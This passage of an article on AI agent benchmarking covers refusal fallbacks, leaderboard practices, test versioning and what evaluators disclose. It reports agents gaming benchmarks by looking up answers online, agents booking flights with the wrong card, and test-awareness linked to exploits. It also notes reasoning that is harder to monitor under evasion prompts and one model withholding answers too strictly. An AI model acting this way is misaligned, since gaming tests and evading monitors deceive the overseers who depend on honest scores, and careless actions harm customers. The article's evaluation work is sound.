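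Anthropic reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, 12.6 points more than the leaderboard, although both used Claude Code at maximum effort. Chance variation within tasks gives that difference a standard error of at most 3.9 points, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. For Claude Opus 5, the two sources differ by only one point. The two teams probably ran or scored Fable 5.1 differently, perhaps in how they treated refusals.

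### When another model answers

The Fable models decline some requests about biology and cybersecurity, including harmless ones that resemble dangerous work. An evaluator can then either let the service pass the request to an older Claude model (a fallback) or mark the task as failed.

*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the outside evaluator Vals AI, shows how much a score can depend on whether attempts that fall back to an older model can count as successes. Vals AI lists its provider, sampling settings, output limit and effort level. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallbacks allowed and 79.03% when every attempt that used one counted as a failure. Of the 267 attempts, 23 used a fallback, and the difference between the two scores means that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

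Other evaluators give only one of the two numbers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis found that the earlier Fable 5 fell back to another model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, and included those answers in the score. That blended score is the one a customer needs if they will use the service with fallbacks, but it partly measures the fallback model, Opus 4.8, so someone comparing models needs the other number.

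### Who runs the leaderboards?

| Leaderboard | Who runs the agents | What it publishes besides scores |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The benchmark's own team | Data from the runs |
| SWE-bench | Mostly the teams that submit agents | Result of each task |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The leaderboard's own team | All agent logs, and costs |

Using one evaluator for all agents removes many accidental differences between them, but the evaluator needs funding. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute supported Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, and most of these sponsors sell models that the leaderboard ranks. Publishing the data partly addresses this conflict of interest, because anyone can then recalculate the ranking.

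SWE-bench relies more on trust. In 2025 its submission checklist included a confirmation from the team that its agent had attempted each task only once and had not used the hidden tests. This confirmation can't reveal a discarded run, but the results for each task are still valuable. Qiu needed them to estimate how strongly tasks from the same repository are related.

Results can be selected a second time when someone republishes them. Epoch AI's chart shows every Terminal-Bench 2.0 run submitted for a model, but its leaderboard lists only the best combination of model and harness. A model that many teams have tried in many harnesses therefore has more chances at a high score on that leaderboard than a model with a single entry.

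### Rerun, regrade or reuse

A leaderboard also has to state which version of the tasks it used. In Terminal-Bench's numbering scheme, adding tasks, rewording instructions or changing memory limits changes the first number and requires a rerun. Loosening a test that rejected valid answers changes the second number and requires only regrading. Correcting the documentation changes the third number and leaves old scores valid.

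Regrading is possible because Terminal-Bench, since version 3.0, has run the agent in one container and the tests in another. When an attempt ends, the system saves the files the agent produced and sends them to the second container. If the maintainers later repair a test, they can run it on the saved files without paying for the model again. The separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

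The first number in the version changed with 4.0 because the maintainers removed eight tasks and changed the resources. Two of the tasks had become too easy to tell models apart, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also fixed 19 other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% on version 3.0 and 37.3% on version 4.0, while Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8% and 44.5%. Comparing one model's old score with the other's new score would give a badly wrong gap between them, and possibly the wrong leader.

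The third category depends on the maintainers' judgement. It includes pinning a task to one version of a software package that used to update automatically. Old scores remain valid after such a change only if earlier attempts used much the same version. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found twelve tasks that had broken because something outside them changed.

### 21,730 attempts and their logs

The most thorough disclosure so far comes from a university project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Running them on hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours.

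The project began partly because earlier results overlapped so little. It was already the official leaderboard for two of the nine benchmarks. On the other seven, the team looked for published results for twelve model settings and found none for 40 of the 84 combinations. Only two of the nine benchmarks had four or more of the models tested in the same harness. Most published scores therefore could not support a comparison between models, even if each had an error bar. These counts don't show how many papers repeat their runs.

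Building a common harness exposed problems that an evaluator could easily miss. Some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling anyone. Services that route requests to several hosts could, by default, supply versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. Some harnesses failed silently, which made the models in them look weaker than they were. Identifying which hosted model was tested therefore requires the provider and the date as well as the name.

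Kapoor and colleagues then used a language model to search the logs from four benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and read the answer there instead of doing the task. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Under pass-or-fail scoring, this counts the same as any other failure, though it is much worse for a customer than if the agent had done nothing.

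Some faults came from the harness or the benchmark's instructions rather than the agents. A harness written for τ-bench contained leaked data. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are instructed not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this instruction so strictly that it sometimes gave no answer even after finding the right information, which made its score too low.

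### Why unattended runs need logs

A person watching an agent would probably notice if it opened a page containing the answers, but the grader gives a copied answer the same mark as a solved task. In an unattended run, the log is therefore the only evidence of how the agent earned its score and whether the team followed its own rules on timeouts, crashes and human help.

The problem has probably grown since Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, which used models from 2025 and earlier. Snorkel AI (2026) automatically checks each trajectory on its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, for signs that the agent has identified the task as a test.

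| Model | Attempts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 6.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.7% |
| Fable 5 | 49.0% |

Snorkel AI found that agents' awareness of being tested tends to accompany attempts to exploit the test, most often by searching for an existing solution. The tasks come from real software projects, so a solution may well be online. However, an agent may also mention hidden tests and then do honest work.

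Cutting off internet access would stop agents from looking up solutions, but it would also take away a tool they normally have. Terminal-Bench leaves the connection open and tells agents not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task. Its developers call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but checking whether a new model still follows it requires reading the logs.

Reading every log is impractical. The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per attempt, although much of this is presumably earlier conversation that the harness sent to the model again. A random sample can still reveal a common problem. If an agent copied the answer in 5% of its successful attempts, someone who read 59 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For a problem that affects one attempt in a thousand, they would have to read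 about 3,000 to have the same chance, so most of the searching has to be automatic, with people checking what it finds.

The model's written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was asked to evade monitoring, partly because the newer model can solve problems with fewer written steps. Records of commands, files and network requests still show what the agent did, whether or not it wrote down why.

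### A checklist for benchmark designers

Good disclosure by the team that ran the test can't make up for a faulty benchmark. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, is for the people who build the tasks. It covers whether an agent needs the tested ability to succeed, whether the grader passes only real successes, and whether the designers report the benchmark's limits and the statistics behind its scores.

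Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench counted some empty replies as successes and that SWE-bench Verified had too few tests for some tasks. They estimated that such faults can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms. Applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. However, a completed checklist is only the benchmark designers' own account, and pre-release reviews of Terminal-Bench 2.0 missed many faults.

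### Cost and secrecy

Evaluators have two fair objections to disclosing more, and the first is cost. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's entry on the science tasks cost $4,997. If that paid for three attempts per task, raising the number to ten would cost nearly $12,000 more, for one model on one benchmark. A large company can afford that but many university groups can't, so a rule requiring ten attempts would leave testing to the companies that sell the models.

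However, OpenAI could fill most of the gaps in its column of the first table at no cost, because it knows how many attempts it made and which harness it used. A small team that can afford only one run can say so and give the upper limit on its error, calculated from the score.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing complete trajectories. A harness may be a firm's main product, and its logs reveal the prompts and methods it uses. Competitors could also train models on the reasoning in those logs. Publishing trajectories can also spoil a benchmark by putting solutions online, where later agents can find them. Terminal-Bench has removed two tasks with public solutions.

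A firm can publish a table of successes and attempts for each task without revealing its methods, and anyone can use that table to calculate an error bar. A firm could also let an outside evaluator search the full set of trajectories and publish what it finds. Some prompts can be shared too, as OpenAI did with the instructions it added for FrontierCode.

### What to publish with a score

Each item in this list would have exposed or explained a problem that somebody has measured or found.

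| What to publish | What happened |
|---|---|
| Exact model, provider and dates of the test | Providers replaced a model's weights under the same name |
| Harness, its version and any added instructions | Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in another |
| Temperature and effort, and how many settings the team tried | DeepSWE-preview lost 11 to 15 points at temperature zero |
| Memory and time limits, including the time stated to the agent | Looser resource limits added 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
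| Benchmark version and excluded tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 changed places between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 |
| Treatment of timeouts, refusals and infrastructure errors | Counting fallbacks as failures cost Fable 5.1 6 points |
| Any human help | GPT-4o solved 21% of AutoPenBench alone and 64% in a setup with help |
| Number of complete runs, including unpublished ones | Four of six published HumanEval agent scores were higher than the best of five reruns |
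| Successes and attempts for each task, and the error-bar formula | Three attempts per task seemed to give a more precise score than ten |
| Trajectories, or an outsider's report on them | Agents looked up the answers online |
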